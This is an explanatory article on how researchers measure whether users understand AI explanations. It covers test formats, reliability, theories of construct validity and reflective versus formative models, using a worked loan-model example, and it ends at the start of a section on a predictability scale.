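# Psychometric validity of tests of whether users understand an AI explanation

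## How understanding of an AI explanation is measured

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to show people how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Its usual aim is for people who receive an explanation to understand something about the system that was hidden from them before. Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they infer it from what people say and do. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, studies when such inferences are sound.

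When a bank's AI model refuses a loan, the applicant might see a bar chart of the factors behind the decision, with a long red bar for existing debt, a shorter red bar for a missed payment, and a green bar for eleven years with the same employer. A researcher can test whether she understood the explanation by asking her directly, quizzing her about the chart, or showing her another applicant's file and asking her to predict the model's decision. Each method produces a score, which the researcher then uses to report whether users understood the explanation.

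Explanation understanding is what a user grasps about an AI system or its decision as a result of an explanation. Psychometricians call it a construct because nobody observes it directly and researchers infer it from behaviour or answers. Accounts differ on what this understanding consists of, and Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) remark in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* that the field still has no clear definition of it.

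### What users are shown

The applicant's bar chart is a feature attribution, which gives each input factor a weight for its part in the decision. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the outcome. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an applicant who would have got the loan with $10,000 more income. A rule-based explanation states a condition ("if debt exceeds half of income, refuse"), and an example-based one shows similar past applicants with their outcomes. A written rationale, now often generated by a language model, gives reasons for the decision in prose.

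Feature attribution is the most common type of explanation in the research. It appears in 44 of the 73 papers that Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024) reviewed in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, and in 58 of the 82 healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) collected in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. Counterfactuals appear in only eight of the healthcare studies, and neither review has a separate category for rationales from a language model.

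The format of an explanation can affect test scores because an explanation can contain the answer to a test question. Someone who has just read that $10,000 more income would have secured the loan only has to remember this to say what the model would decide at that income. Someone who saw a bar chart has to work out the answer, and may not be able to, because the chart gives no threshold. The first person may therefore score higher only because the question suited the format of their explanation.

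### Five measures

Most studies use one or more of five measures. For each measure, the table gives an invented item about the loan case and the number of papers in the survey by Lai and colleagues that used the measure. Some papers used several.

| Measure | Sample item | Papers in Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "I understand how the AI decides on loans." (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | 9 |
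| Comprehension quiz | "Which factor counted most against this applicant?" (four options) | 4 |
| Forward simulation | "This is a new applicant's file. Will the AI approve or refuse?" | 13 |
| Counterfactual simulation | "The AI refused this applicant. What would it decide if her debt were half as large?" | 2 |
| Description in one's own words | "Explain how the AI decides who gets a loan." | 3 |

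In a self-rating, users report how well they understand, usually on an agreement scale. The wording varies. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, quotes "I understand this decision algorithm" alongside statements that the explanation helps the user to understand. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), the report of a 2025 seminar on evaluating explanations, adds "I can predict how the model will behave". These items cover understanding of an algorithm, the helpfulness of an explanation and the user's own skill at prediction, so a person could sensibly agree with one and reject the others. Self-ratings are easy to collect and suit any system, but they measure what users believe about their understanding. *Features of Explainability* (2022) points out that people tend to overestimate how well they understand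 complex causal mechanisms.

A comprehension quiz has right and wrong answers, but how well it measures understanding depends heavily on the answer format. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) notes that multiple choice can overstate understanding because users may guess or recognise an answer they could not have produced. The scoring method also matters. Lai and colleagues describe one scheme that multiplies the correctness of each answer by the user's confidence in it and sums the products. Two users with identical answers can then receive different scores, because the total reflects how confident each user tends to be as well as what they know.

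Forward simulation is a task in which the user predicts what the AI will output for a new input. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) writes the prediction as a function of two things, the attributes of the case (x) and the explanation (g):

user's prediction = f_user(x, g)

Researchers choose whether users can see the explanation during the test, and this changes what the score measures. If the explanation is visible, the score measures whether users can use it to work out the model's prediction; otherwise, it measures what they have learned about the model. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) lists three earlier studies that used the same data points to explain the model and to test users, so users could answer correctly from memory without understanding the model. The paper calls for consensus on proper procedure.

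Users can also score well by guessing. On ten approve-or-refuse cases, a guesser gets five right on average, and about one guesser in eighteen gets eight or more. If the model refuses seven applicants in ten, a user who always answers "refuse" scores 70% without looking at anything. An experienced loan officer may also predict the model well from prior knowledge, because it happens to lend as she does. Stumpf and colleagues recommend testing users both before and after the explanation, which removes part of this problem. It does not help when a model is too complicated for anyone to simulate mentally. Rong and colleagues cite a caution from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton that simulation is a reasonable measure only for models simple enough for a person to capture.

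Counterfactual simulation tests whether users know how the AI's output changes when the input changes, and it can take the form of two tasks. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, users see an altered case and predict the model's response. In *Rules or Weights?*, users alter the case themselves and succeed if the model's output flips. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, would say these tasks require different abilities, predicting and intervening, because users reason forward from conditions in the first and backward from a desired result in the second. The tasks also have different weaknesses. Users can guess at a prediction, while users asked to reverse a refusal can enter an extreme value, such as an income of ten million, and will probably succeed even if they understand very little.

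Asking users to describe the AI's rule in their own words leaves the least room for lucky guesses, because there are no options to choose from. But the answers are harder to score. Someone has to decide in advance what a correct description contains, and raters have to agree on which answers contain it. A fluent writer also has an advantage unrelated to understanding the AI, while a user who can predict the AI's decisions well may be unable to put the rule into words.

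Researchers have also asked users to name the features the model uses, predict when it will be wrong, or estimate its accuracy. These tasks are rarer, and most of them work like a quiz or a simulation task with a different question.

### Explanation, decision or system

All five measures leave open what the user is supposed to have understood. The applicant may understand the explanation, and know that a red bar counts against her and a longer bar counts for more. She may understand the decision, and know that her debt was the main reason for this refusal. Or she may understand the system, and know how the model treats debt, income and missed payments across applicants in general. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, call knowing how the system made a particular decision "local understanding" and knowing how it works in general "global understanding". Which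 kind a person needs depends on their role. In a hiring example from Speith and colleagues, a rejected candidate wants the reason for one output, whereas a manager who must answer for the decisions needs to know how the system uses candidates' information.

Users who succeed at one level may still fail at the next. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues describe a study in which most of the domain experts found the visual displays easy to interpret and could pick out the major and minor features, yet did not come to understand the model. They also describe a questionnaire that covered both levels. It was for a clinical tool, CORONET, and had one item on whether users understood when and why the tool might give a wrong recommendation and another on whether a scatterplot was easy to interpret. It would be hard to say what an average of those two answers measures.

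Written rationales widen the gap between understanding an explanation and understanding the model. In a talk summarised by Stumpf and colleagues, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defines an explanation as a well-founded argument for a conclusion, which need not reflect what the model actually did. A user could follow every step of such an argument and still know nothing about how the model reached its output. The same can happen with a chart. Kim and colleagues note that users may find an explanation understandable even when it misrepresents the model. Users' answers to "was this explanation clear?" are therefore not evidence that they understood the AI.

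### What studies do in practice

Most papers on explainable AI include no human study. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, or 0.7%. They looked for human studies only among the 253 papers whose terms suggested human involvement, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Rong and colleagues cite a figure of about 20%, but they count only projects that evaluate explanations in some way, whereas many of the 18,254 papers propose a method or merely mention interpretability.

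When researchers involve users, understanding is one of the attributes they measure most often. Kim and colleagues found that 31 of 77 user studies measured understanding of the system, second only to the 46 that measured trust. They acknowledge that including "understandable" and "trust" among their search terms biased the sample towards both. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, who did not search for those words, found that a similar proportion of healthcare studies measured understanding, 33 of 82.

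The reviews disagree about which kind of measure is most common. In the healthcare sample, 17 of the 33 studies that measured understanding relied on self-report alone, and only two used questionnaires to draw out users' mental models, their internal pictures of how the system works. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, forward simulation was the most common single measure. Tests lead by less in that survey if self-report includes ratings of ease, intuitiveness, transparency and confidence in one's own predictions, with 22 papers using some form of test and 17 using some form of self-report. Different study populations probably explain part of the disagreement. Healthcare studies draw mostly on people with medical training, who have little time, and a rating takes seconds while a set of simulation cases takes half an hour. Lai and colleagues drew on computing conferences, where many studies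 use lay participants and artificial tasks.

Of the 97 papers in the survey by Rong and colleagues, 38 measured users' understanding of the model. Thirteen of these used only self-report, 16 used only a performance task, and nine used both. Only those nine had the data to check whether the two measures agreed.

Researchers also tend to write their own questions. In the review by Kim and colleagues, only 19 of the 73 papers used an evaluation framework that another paper in the sample also used, and even then the procedures varied. Lai and colleagues describe the same habit, especially for survey items, and add that many papers do not publish their items, so others cannot reuse them. Five years later, *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that purpose-built scales are still common for many constructs in human-AI interaction. It collected 1,429 questionnaire items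 on constructs related to perceived value alignment, a neighbouring topic. Only 274 remained after the items were reworded to remove references to particular systems and tasks, and the repetitive, irrelevant and overly specific ones were discarded. Much of the apparent variety came from different wordings of the same question. Researchers who do start from an existing instrument often alter it. For example, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used five rating items adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman and colleagues.

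*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) makes a common argument for tests over ratings, which is that testing a user's mental model is less subjective than self-report and more comparable across studies. Tests are certainly less subjective, but their results are comparable only if the studies share a test or at least know how their tests relate. If one team reports 70% on its own ten loan cases and another reports 60% on its own twelve medical cases, the gap could come from the explanations, the models, the difficulty of the cases or the people, and the two percentages alone can't separate these causes.

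### Reliability and validity

Classical test theory, the oldest and simplest model in psychometrics, starts from an equation:

observed score = true score + error, or X = T + E

The true score is the average a person would get if they could take the same test endlessly under the same conditions, without learning or tiring. Error is whatever pushes a given result above or below that average, such as a lucky guess or a misread question. If error is unrelated to the true score, the variances add up, and reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that is not random error:

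reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Reliability is the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from differences in their true scores, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). It depends on the group as well as the test. If the true-score variance is 4 and the error variance is 1, the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. In a more uniform group with a true-score variance of 1, the same test with the same error variance has a reliability of 1/2, or 0.5.

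Longer tests are more reliable, because chance errors on separate items partly cancel out. If a test has a reliability of 0.5, doubling its length with equally good items raises it to 0.67. According to *Features of Explainability*, many user studies of counterfactual explanations have too few test items, or too few participants, for confidence in their findings.

The term "true score" is misleading, because it means only the score a test would give on average, whatever the test measures. Validity is how far a score supports the interpretation placed on it. Theorists dispute what that involves, but a small example shows that reliability does not guarantee validity. Four users see the loan chart and rate their understanding from 1 to 7. The last column gives each user's actual understanding on a scale from 0 to 10, which no real study has.

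| User | True score | Error | Observed self-rating | Actual understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +1 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 6 | +1 | 7 | 3 |
| D | 6 | −1 | 5 | 9 |

The true scores have a variance of 4, the errors 1 and the observed ratings 5, so the reliability is 0.8, which most researchers would accept. But the correlation between the observed ratings and actual understanding is zero. The ratings consistently measure confidence instead, since A understands the model well but doubts that understanding, while C is sure of understanding it but does not. Adding more items of the same kind would make this worse in a way, because the reliability would rise towards 1 and the paper would look more rigorous, while the correlation with understanding stayed at zero.

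Low reliability limits validity. Random error correlates with nothing, so a score's correlation with the construct it is meant to measure cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For example, a forward simulation test with a reliability of 0.25 can correlate with understanding at 0.5 at most, however well its cases are chosen. A test must therefore be reliable to be valid, but researchers still need other evidence to show that it measures understanding.

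Real studies lack the last column of the table, so that evidence has to come from other sources, including the pattern of correlations between measures. Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree. If users who do well at forward simulation also describe the loan model's rule correctly, each result gives some support to the other. Agreement between two self-ratings is weaker evidence, because a user who tends to tick "agree" will score higher on both. This is an example of method variance, the psychometric term for variation that comes from how something is measured.

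Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure is distinct from measures of other constructs. A self-rating of understanding that correlates closely with trust in the bank, or with satisfaction with the screen design, may be measuring general goodwill. Hoffman and colleagues use the term differently, to mean a scale's ability to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. A scale could do that without separating understanding from satisfaction, because a good explanation may well raise both.

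## What validity and understanding mean in theory

Suppose a user sees bar charts for a dozen of the loan model's decisions, then predicts its decisions on twenty new files and gets sixteen right. A researcher who reports that this user understands the model is claiming more than the score shows. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what justifies such an inference, and their accounts of validity require different evidence. What understanding consists of is also disputed, and the answer affects how scores on different tasks should relate to each other.

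### A network of lawful relations

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association divided validity studies into four types. Predictive and concurrent studies compare a test with a criterion, an outcome that the tester already accepts as the thing to be measured. Content studies examine whether the items fairly sample a known set of tasks. The committee added construct validity for attributes that have no adequate criterion or set of tasks. Understanding is such an attribute, because it means more than accuracy on, say, twenty loan files, and researchers have no better measure to check that accuracy against.

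Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to study construct validity. In their view, explaining what a construct is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called the system of laws a nomological network. These laws can be statistical, and they can link two constructs, two observable quantities, or one of each. Some must involve observable quantities, or the network would predict nothing.

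Their main example is a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Further results support the anxiety interpretation. The scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, though they should if the test measured ambition.

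A researcher who followed this approach would first write down what explanation understanding relates to, clearly enough for others to reject it. The network might contain the laws that clearer explanations increase understanding and that people who understand a model can describe its rule. If forward simulation measures understanding, scores should then rise with a clearer explanation and correlate with the quality of users' descriptions. The researcher would also have to rule out other interpretations of the scores. Cronbach and Meehl mention a similar test, in which researchers measured empathy by asking a judge to predict how a briefly observed person would answer a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended partly on how the judge saw people in general, so they were not evidence of insight into anyone in particular. Forward simulation has the same problem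 when a user predicts loan decisions from a general idea of how banks behave.

Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single coefficient could express construct validity, but they showed how to set limits on it. Suppose a theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. At least 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) is then irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, perhaps 36% or more is relevant, so the relevant share is between 36% and 84%. The same calculation probably can't be used with forward simulation and users' knowledge of lending, because it requires the two attributes to be independent, and knowledge of lending probably affects how much a user learns from a loan explanation.

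Critics of this account can object that psychology has few laws firm enough to define anything. Cronbach and Meehl concede much of this. They write that nobody will know exactly what anxiety is until all the laws involving it are known, and that constructs in a sparse network are only loosely defined. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, proposes moving away from nomological networks and evaluating scientific theories by how well they explain. By contrast, Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the problem is that few researchers have used the networks to quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

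Research on explainable AI has very few established laws about understanding, so the criticism applies fully to it. Still, even a sparse network of laws can produce predictions that fail, and a field can start from poor measures. Cronbach and Meehl use the example of the thermometer, which people first accepted because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. It later replaced touch as the standard because it behaved more regularly.

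### One judgement that includes consequences

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) rejected the division of validity into types. He defined validity as one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of a score and the actions people take because of it. In an earlier book-length essay, Messick (1987) distinguished two grounds for justifying a test (evidence and consequences) and two functions of testing (interpretation and use), and treated their combinations as facets of construct validity.

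Messick's framework is most useful for the two threats to validity it identifies. Construct underrepresentation means that a test is too narrow. Forward simulation has this problem if understanding a loan model includes being able to explain it, since users never have to give an explanation. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than understanding affects the scores. It can make a test too hard for some people, such as colour-blind users who cannot tell red bars from green ones in a chart, or too easy for others, such as loan officers who can draw on their experience.

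Messick admits that what counts as irrelevant is often contentious. For example, the ability to communicate mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs to the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. Similarly, chart reading contaminates a test of whether users understand the loan model, but it is part of what a test of whether they understand the explanation should measure.

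On Messick's account, the researcher would also have to consider what happens when people use the score. Suppose the bank lets only employees who score at least 80% overrule the model, and most employees at one branch fail. If they fail because the charts use financial English that they read slowly, the test is partly measuring English, and the harm to them counts against its validity. If they fail because they understand the model less well, the test is measuring what it should, and the problem is the bank's policy.

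Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word "validity" covers two incompatible concerns, whether a score means what a researcher says it means and whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends joining them because an interpretation is always for some purpose. She cites the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the reference work of three American professional associations, which defines validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for proposed uses of tests. The dispute makes little difference to a laboratory study that compares two chart designs and makes no decisions about individuals, but it would matter a good deal if employers or regulators used tests of understanding to decide who is fit to oversee an AI system.

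### An argument from score to use

Kane, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, set out a more procedural account in 2013. The researcher writes down every inference that leads from the test responses to the proposed interpretation and use, along with the assumptions behind each one. Validation then means checking whether the argument is complete and coherent and whether its assumptions are plausible. For the bank's test, the argument might run as follows:

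1. The answer key records what the model really decided, so each point stands for a correct prediction.
2. The twenty files are a fair sample, so sixteen correct predictions show roughly how well the user would do on similar files.
3. The user predicts well because of what the charts taught about the model, rather than by luck or from experience of lending.
4. Someone who has learned this about the model will notice its bad decisions, so the bank can let that person overrule it.

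The first step is easy to check. The second fails if someone chose the files because they were clear-cut. The third needs a comparison with people who never saw the charts. The fourth is the weakest, because a user can correctly predict that the model will refuse an applicant without knowing that the refusal is a mistake.

Kane notes that ambitious claims, such as claims about constructs, tend to be more useful than modest ones but need more support. Kane also holds that evidence for an interpretation does not by itself justify a use, and that rejecting a use does not necessarily invalidate the interpretation. This preserves much of Cizek's separation between meaning and use, although Kane keeps both within one argument.

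The main objection to Kane's approach is that it leaves open what it means for a test to measure an attribute. A researcher could write an argument about "explanation understanding" without saying whether such an attribute exists. The best reply is that how much the researcher has to settle depends on the claim. Stopping at the second step involves no claim about any attribute, but a researcher who goes on to the third has to say what the user learned and how it produced the answers. Kane's method still provides no standard for judging that account.

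### The attribute as the cause of the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They conclude that researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores, rather than how it relates to other attributes. This position directly opposes Cronbach and Meehl's. In a later chapter on psychometric networks, Borsboom gives the example of a mercury thermometer, which measures temperature because heat makes the mercury expand. Anyone who knows this knows why the thermometer works and how to improve it.

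For forward simulation, the researcher would need a similar account of how understanding produces correct predictions. Perhaps users learn from the charts that the model gives most weight to debt, remember this, and apply it to each new file. If so, their mistakes should follow from their beliefs. A user who wrongly thinks long employment outweighs debt should fail on files that combine long employment with debt and do well on the rest. Random mistakes would suggest guessing, even if the total score were the same.

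The psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma replied that this standard is elegant but impractical, because psychologists know so little about cognitive processes that they struggle even to say what an attribute is. Sijtsma prefers to treat attributes as principles for organising related behaviours that help to predict other things. In a chapter, Borsboom accepts the criticism for broad attributes such as general intelligence and neuroticism. After years of trying, Borsboom could not give a believable account of how general intelligence causes someone's answer to "Who wrote the Iliad?". But Borsboom keeps the causal account for narrower tests, such as recalling a string of digits while counting backwards, where success on every item plausibly depends on working memory.

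Understanding one small loan model seems closer to the working memory case. It concerns a few facts about debt, income and missed payments, and a researcher can trace how each fact would affect each answer. A general ability to understand AI systems would be much closer to intelligence, and the causal account would probably have the same difficulties with it.

### Five sources of validity evidence

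Researchers can use the *Standards* without choosing between these theories. The *Standards* describe five sources of evidence, all of which bear on a single concept of validity. The table applies these sources to a forward simulation test of the loan model.

| Source of evidence | What a researcher would examine |
|---|---|
| Test content | Whether the files cover the factors the model uses, including cases where they pull in different directions |
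| Response processes | How users reach their predictions, for example by asking them to think aloud |
| Internal structure | Whether answers to different items correlate in the way the theory of understanding implies |
| Relations to other variables | Whether scores agree with other measures of understanding, differ from measures of trust, and respond to a better explanation |
| Consequences of testing | What happens to people when someone acts on the scores, and whether flaws in the test are to blame |

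Evidence on response processes can change what a score means. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the Relative Movement Test, a Navy aptitude test that turned out to involve two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Messick thinks direct study of response processes may be the most illuminating evidence of all. Borsboom (2006) complained that in practice psychologists still mostly computed internal consistency coefficients, ran principal component analyses and inspected correlation matrices by eye, much as they had in the 1950s.

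Internal consistency, the degree to which the items of a test correlate with each other, supports an interpretation of the test's scores only if the theory of the attribute predicts that the items should correlate closely. Cronbach and Meehl point out that high internal consistency can even lower validity. To study how scores relate to other variables, researchers can go beyond single correlations and use a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which compares several attributes, each measured in several ways.

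### What understanding consists of

A researcher therefore needs a theory of understanding before deciding what pattern of scores to look for. None of the main theories comes with a statistical model, so researchers have to infer what each one predicts about scores.

Speith and colleagues describe understanding in terms of abilities, which they group into six clusters:

- recognising what a piece of information means
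- assessing whether an output is adequate
- predicting what the system will do
- intervening to change the result
- explaining how the system works
- designing such a system

Speith and colleagues arrange the six clusters of abilities in a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom and designing at the top, because some abilities tend to be more demanding than others. Forward simulation measures only the ability to predict. Speith and colleagues would not accept self-ratings as a substitute for any of the six clusters.

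Speith and colleagues say that the order of abilities in the pyramid is loose, so a user can have a higher ability without all the lower ones. For example, someone who knows nothing about hiring may be able to explain how a hiring system works but not assess whether one of its rankings was appropriate. On this account, researchers should expect a profile of partly related abilities, and a total score would hide which ones a user lacks. If the order were strict, a total would show which abilities a user had, because only four of the eight possible combinations of passes and failures on recognising, assessing and explaining could occur: none, the first, the first two, or all three.

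Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish two types of understanding, each of which can range from shallow to deep. Comprehension is knowing that something is the case, and enabledness is knowing how to do or decide something. Their example is a short program that prints the lyrics of a song about 99 bottles. A person with shallow comprehension knows that the program repeats some lines while a counter is above zero, and a person with shallow enabledness can make it start at 77. Deep comprehension includes noticing that the program will eventually print "1 bottles", and deep enabledness includes being able to fix it.

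A person can have deep enabledness but shallow comprehension. Native speakers of English, for example, use the present progressive correctly but often cannot say why they chose it. Buschmeier and colleagues nevertheless regard the two types as interdependent, and think that nobody reaches the deepest enabledness without some comprehension. This suggests that understanding has two correlated dimensions. Forward simulation would mainly reflect enabledness, while descriptions in users' own words would mainly reflect comprehension. Almost no users should score very high on enabledness and very low on comprehension, a pattern that would be visible in a graph of the two scores but not in an ordinary correlation coefficient.

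Philosophers also distinguish between understanding why something happened and understanding a subject matter, which roughly correspond to local and global understanding. Speith and colleagues cite the philosopher Alison Hills, who associates understanding why with abilities such as following an explanation, putting it in one's own words and drawing conclusions about relevantly similar cases. Understanding why applies to a particular decision, so a user might understand a refusal based on debt but not one based on missed payments. Researchers should therefore expect a user's understanding to vary across decisions.

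Understanding a subject depends on grasping how its parts fit together. Buschmeier and colleagues report the philosophical view that isolated facts are enough for knowledge but not for understanding, though they themselves treat the difference as marginal at best. Which view a researcher takes affects which questions belong in a test. If the difference is marginal, the researcher can count how many facts about debt, income and employment a user knows. Otherwise, the test needs cases where the facts interact, such as an applicant with heavy debt and a long work history. If users' grasp of the whole model affects all their answers about it, the scores should mostly follow one dimension. However, some psychometricians doubt that understanding is a quantity at all, and if they are right, even a single dimension might only rank people.

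### Reflective and formative constructs

The same set of abilities can relate to understanding in two ways. In a reflective construct, the attribute causes the answers. In a formative construct, the components together make up the attribute. For an item j, and for a construct with three components, the two models are:

reflective: answer_j = λ_j × understanding + error_j

formative: understanding = w₁ × predicting + w₂ × intervening + w₃ × explaining

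In the reflective model, λ_j states how strongly understanding affects item j. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to understanding, the covariance between two items is:

Cov(answer_j, answer_k) = λ_j × λ_k × Var(understanding)

This is positive whenever users differ in how much they understand and understanding raises both scores. Borsboom's chapter explains this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's idea of a common cause. Smoking causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer, so the two are correlated in the population, but not among people who smoke the same amount.

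Suppose half of the users understand the loan model. They answer each of two questions correctly 90% of the time, and the other users do so 50% of the time. Within each group, whether a user gets one question right doesn't help predict whether they get the other right. Across both groups, 70% of answers to each question are correct, so if the answers were unrelated, 49% of users would get both right. In fact 53% do, because users who get the first question right are more likely to understand the model, and so more likely to get the second right.

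The formative model makes no such prediction. Its equation combines the three abilities without specifying how they relate to each other. The usual example is socioeconomic status, which sociologists often measure by combining income, education and occupation into one index. A lottery win raises a person's index without improving their education. Likewise, a user who practises on hundreds of loan files may get better at predicting without getting better at explaining. Even if the abilities were uncorrelated, their total would be a reasonable summary, provided the researcher could justify the weights.

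The choice of model therefore affects which items researchers can drop from a test. In a reflective test, they can drop one of several good items and still measure the same attribute, only less reliably. In a formative test, dropping the explaining task changes what "understanding" means. If researchers remove every task that correlates poorly with the others, they may end up with a highly consistent test that measures only prediction but is still called a test of understanding.

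It is unclear whether a reflective or a formative model fits explanation understanding. The philosopher Maya Krishnan writes that practical ability is "more plausibly a consequence of interpretability" than what interpretability consists in. If she is right, a reflective model is the natural choice. Speith and colleagues consider the same objection to their own account, which is easier to read as formative because it defines understanding, for the purposes of explainable AI, in terms of abilities. They grant, however, that on a more demanding philosophical account those abilities would be only fallible signs of understanding.

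Correlated scores alone cannot show that abilities have a common cause, because abilities can also affect one another directly. For example, a user who can explain that debt outweighs income can use that explanation to predict the AI model's output. Borsboom now thinks that many psychological tests measure attributes that are linked in this way and have no common cause. Ordinary reflective models fit data from such networks reasonably well. Method variance can also produce correlations. A researcher who favours the reflective model would therefore need some evidence of the process, such as a finding that one change in what users believe about the AI model changes their answers on several tasks.

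### Reporting only task performance

Given these difficulties, a researcher might prefer to drop the construct of understanding and report only, for example, that users with the explanation predicted 80% of the model's decisions while users without it predicted 65%. Krishnan similarly argues that concepts such as understanding are too nebulous to help with the ethical problems that opaque AI raises, so researchers should work directly on what people want from AI systems, such as fairness.

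If the bank only wants to know which of two charts leads to more correct predictions on these files, a well-run comparison answers the question. Cronbach and Meehl likewise accept that, in their anxiety example, a tester could use the score to predict sweating after bad exam news without saying anything about anxiety.

Some claims about new cases also need no construct. If the researcher drew the twenty files at random from the bank's archive, they can use sampling theory to estimate how accurate a user would be on the rest of the archive. For a user with sixteen correct answers, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%. The interval is wide, but calculating it requires no assumption about what the user has in mind.

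Sampling theory does not help when the new cases come from outside the archive. For example, the bank may start lending to students, or the researcher may want to know whether users will notice the model's mistakes. Cronbach and Meehl argue that people who use tests in practice constantly face such questions. A counsellor using an anxiety test usually has to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has correlated the test with any outcome, and so relies on what psychologists know about anxiety in general. Likewise, a researcher who expects users to predict well on student loans has to claim that they learned something that still applies, such as the weight the model gives to debt. This is a claim about an unobserved attribute, even if the researcher never calls it understanding.

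Speith and colleagues add that different aims often require the same abilities. A rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess what led to the rejection. An auditor also needs to assess the hiring system's overall statistics and to predict whether it will remain fair. A researcher who knows which explanations improve assessment can help both of them without studying each aim separately. This is a good reason to keep concepts of particular abilities, but it doesn't show that anyone needs a single score for understanding. For many studies, the claim that "users could predict the model's decisions on files of this kind" would be more accurate and easier to defend than a general claim about understanding.

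### A network for explanation understanding

A researcher who wants to make the broader claim can start from a small network. Speith and colleagues use a chain in which explanations improve understanding, which then helps to achieve aims such as fairness and justified trust. The table adds prior knowledge and reliance. Trust here means a user's confidence in the AI, and reliance means acting on its output. The links are hypotheses to test, and some are much better supported than others.

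| Link | Expected relation |
|---|---|
| Explanation quality → understanding | Positive, if the explanation is faithful to the model and users can read it |
| Prior knowledge → understanding | Often positive, but uneven |
| Prior knowledge → forward simulation score | Positive even without an explanation, if the model behaves as an expert would expect |
| Understanding → trust | Positive for a good model, negative for a poor one |
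| Understanding → reliance | More reliance when the AI is right, less when it is wrong |
| Trust → reliance | Positive |

Prior knowledge appears twice because it can raise a score in two ways. It may help a user learn from the explanation, which is a real gain in understanding, or let the user answer without the explanation. Buschmeier and colleagues also report that prior knowledge does not always help, and that its effect on learning does not simply add to the effect of explaining. A researcher who assumes a straight-line relationship could therefore mistake a complicated effect for a faulty test.

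The links to trust are the least certain. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) lists the relation between explainable AI and trustworthiness among the field's open questions. A good reason not to expect a positive relation between understanding and trust everywhere is that someone who comes to understand a bad model should trust it less.

Overall reliance is a poor test of understanding because a user who understands an AI may rely on it less and make better decisions. Suppose an AI gives the right answer in 80 of 100 approve-or-refuse cases. A user who always follows it gets 80 cases right. A user who understands it might follow 76 of the correct answers and only six of the wrong ones. This user relies on the AI 82 times and gets 90 cases right, because rejecting the other 14 wrong answers also leads to the right decision. A researcher who expected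 more reliance would wrongly conclude that the explanation had failed.

When a prediction from the network fails, Cronbach and Meehl see three possible reasons: the test does not measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the study did not test the prediction properly. Suppose a chart expected to improve understanding does not raise forward simulation scores. The test may mainly measure knowledge of lending, the chart may not improve understanding, or the files may have been so easy that everyone scored near the maximum. The researcher can replace the files and repeat the study, or revise the network, but Cronbach and Meehl require new data to test any revision. If the chart still did not raise scores with harder files, but did make users' own descriptions of the model more accurate, the forward simulation test would be the most likely source of the failure.

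## Evidence from developing questionnaires

Researchers who ask users to rate their own understanding usually write the items themselves and use them untested. Psychometricians instead write far more items than they need, ask experts and ordinary respondents to criticise them, then collect ratings from a larger sample and keep the items that work best. Ratings on the remaining items usually correlate strongly, but few developers of scales for explainable AI have tested whether this is because the items all reflect understanding.

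### Sixty items become six

In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a scale that measures how well users feel they can predict a system's behaviour. This feeling is close to what many people mean by understanding. When the researchers asked 20 crowdworkers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, most mentioned predictability without prompting.

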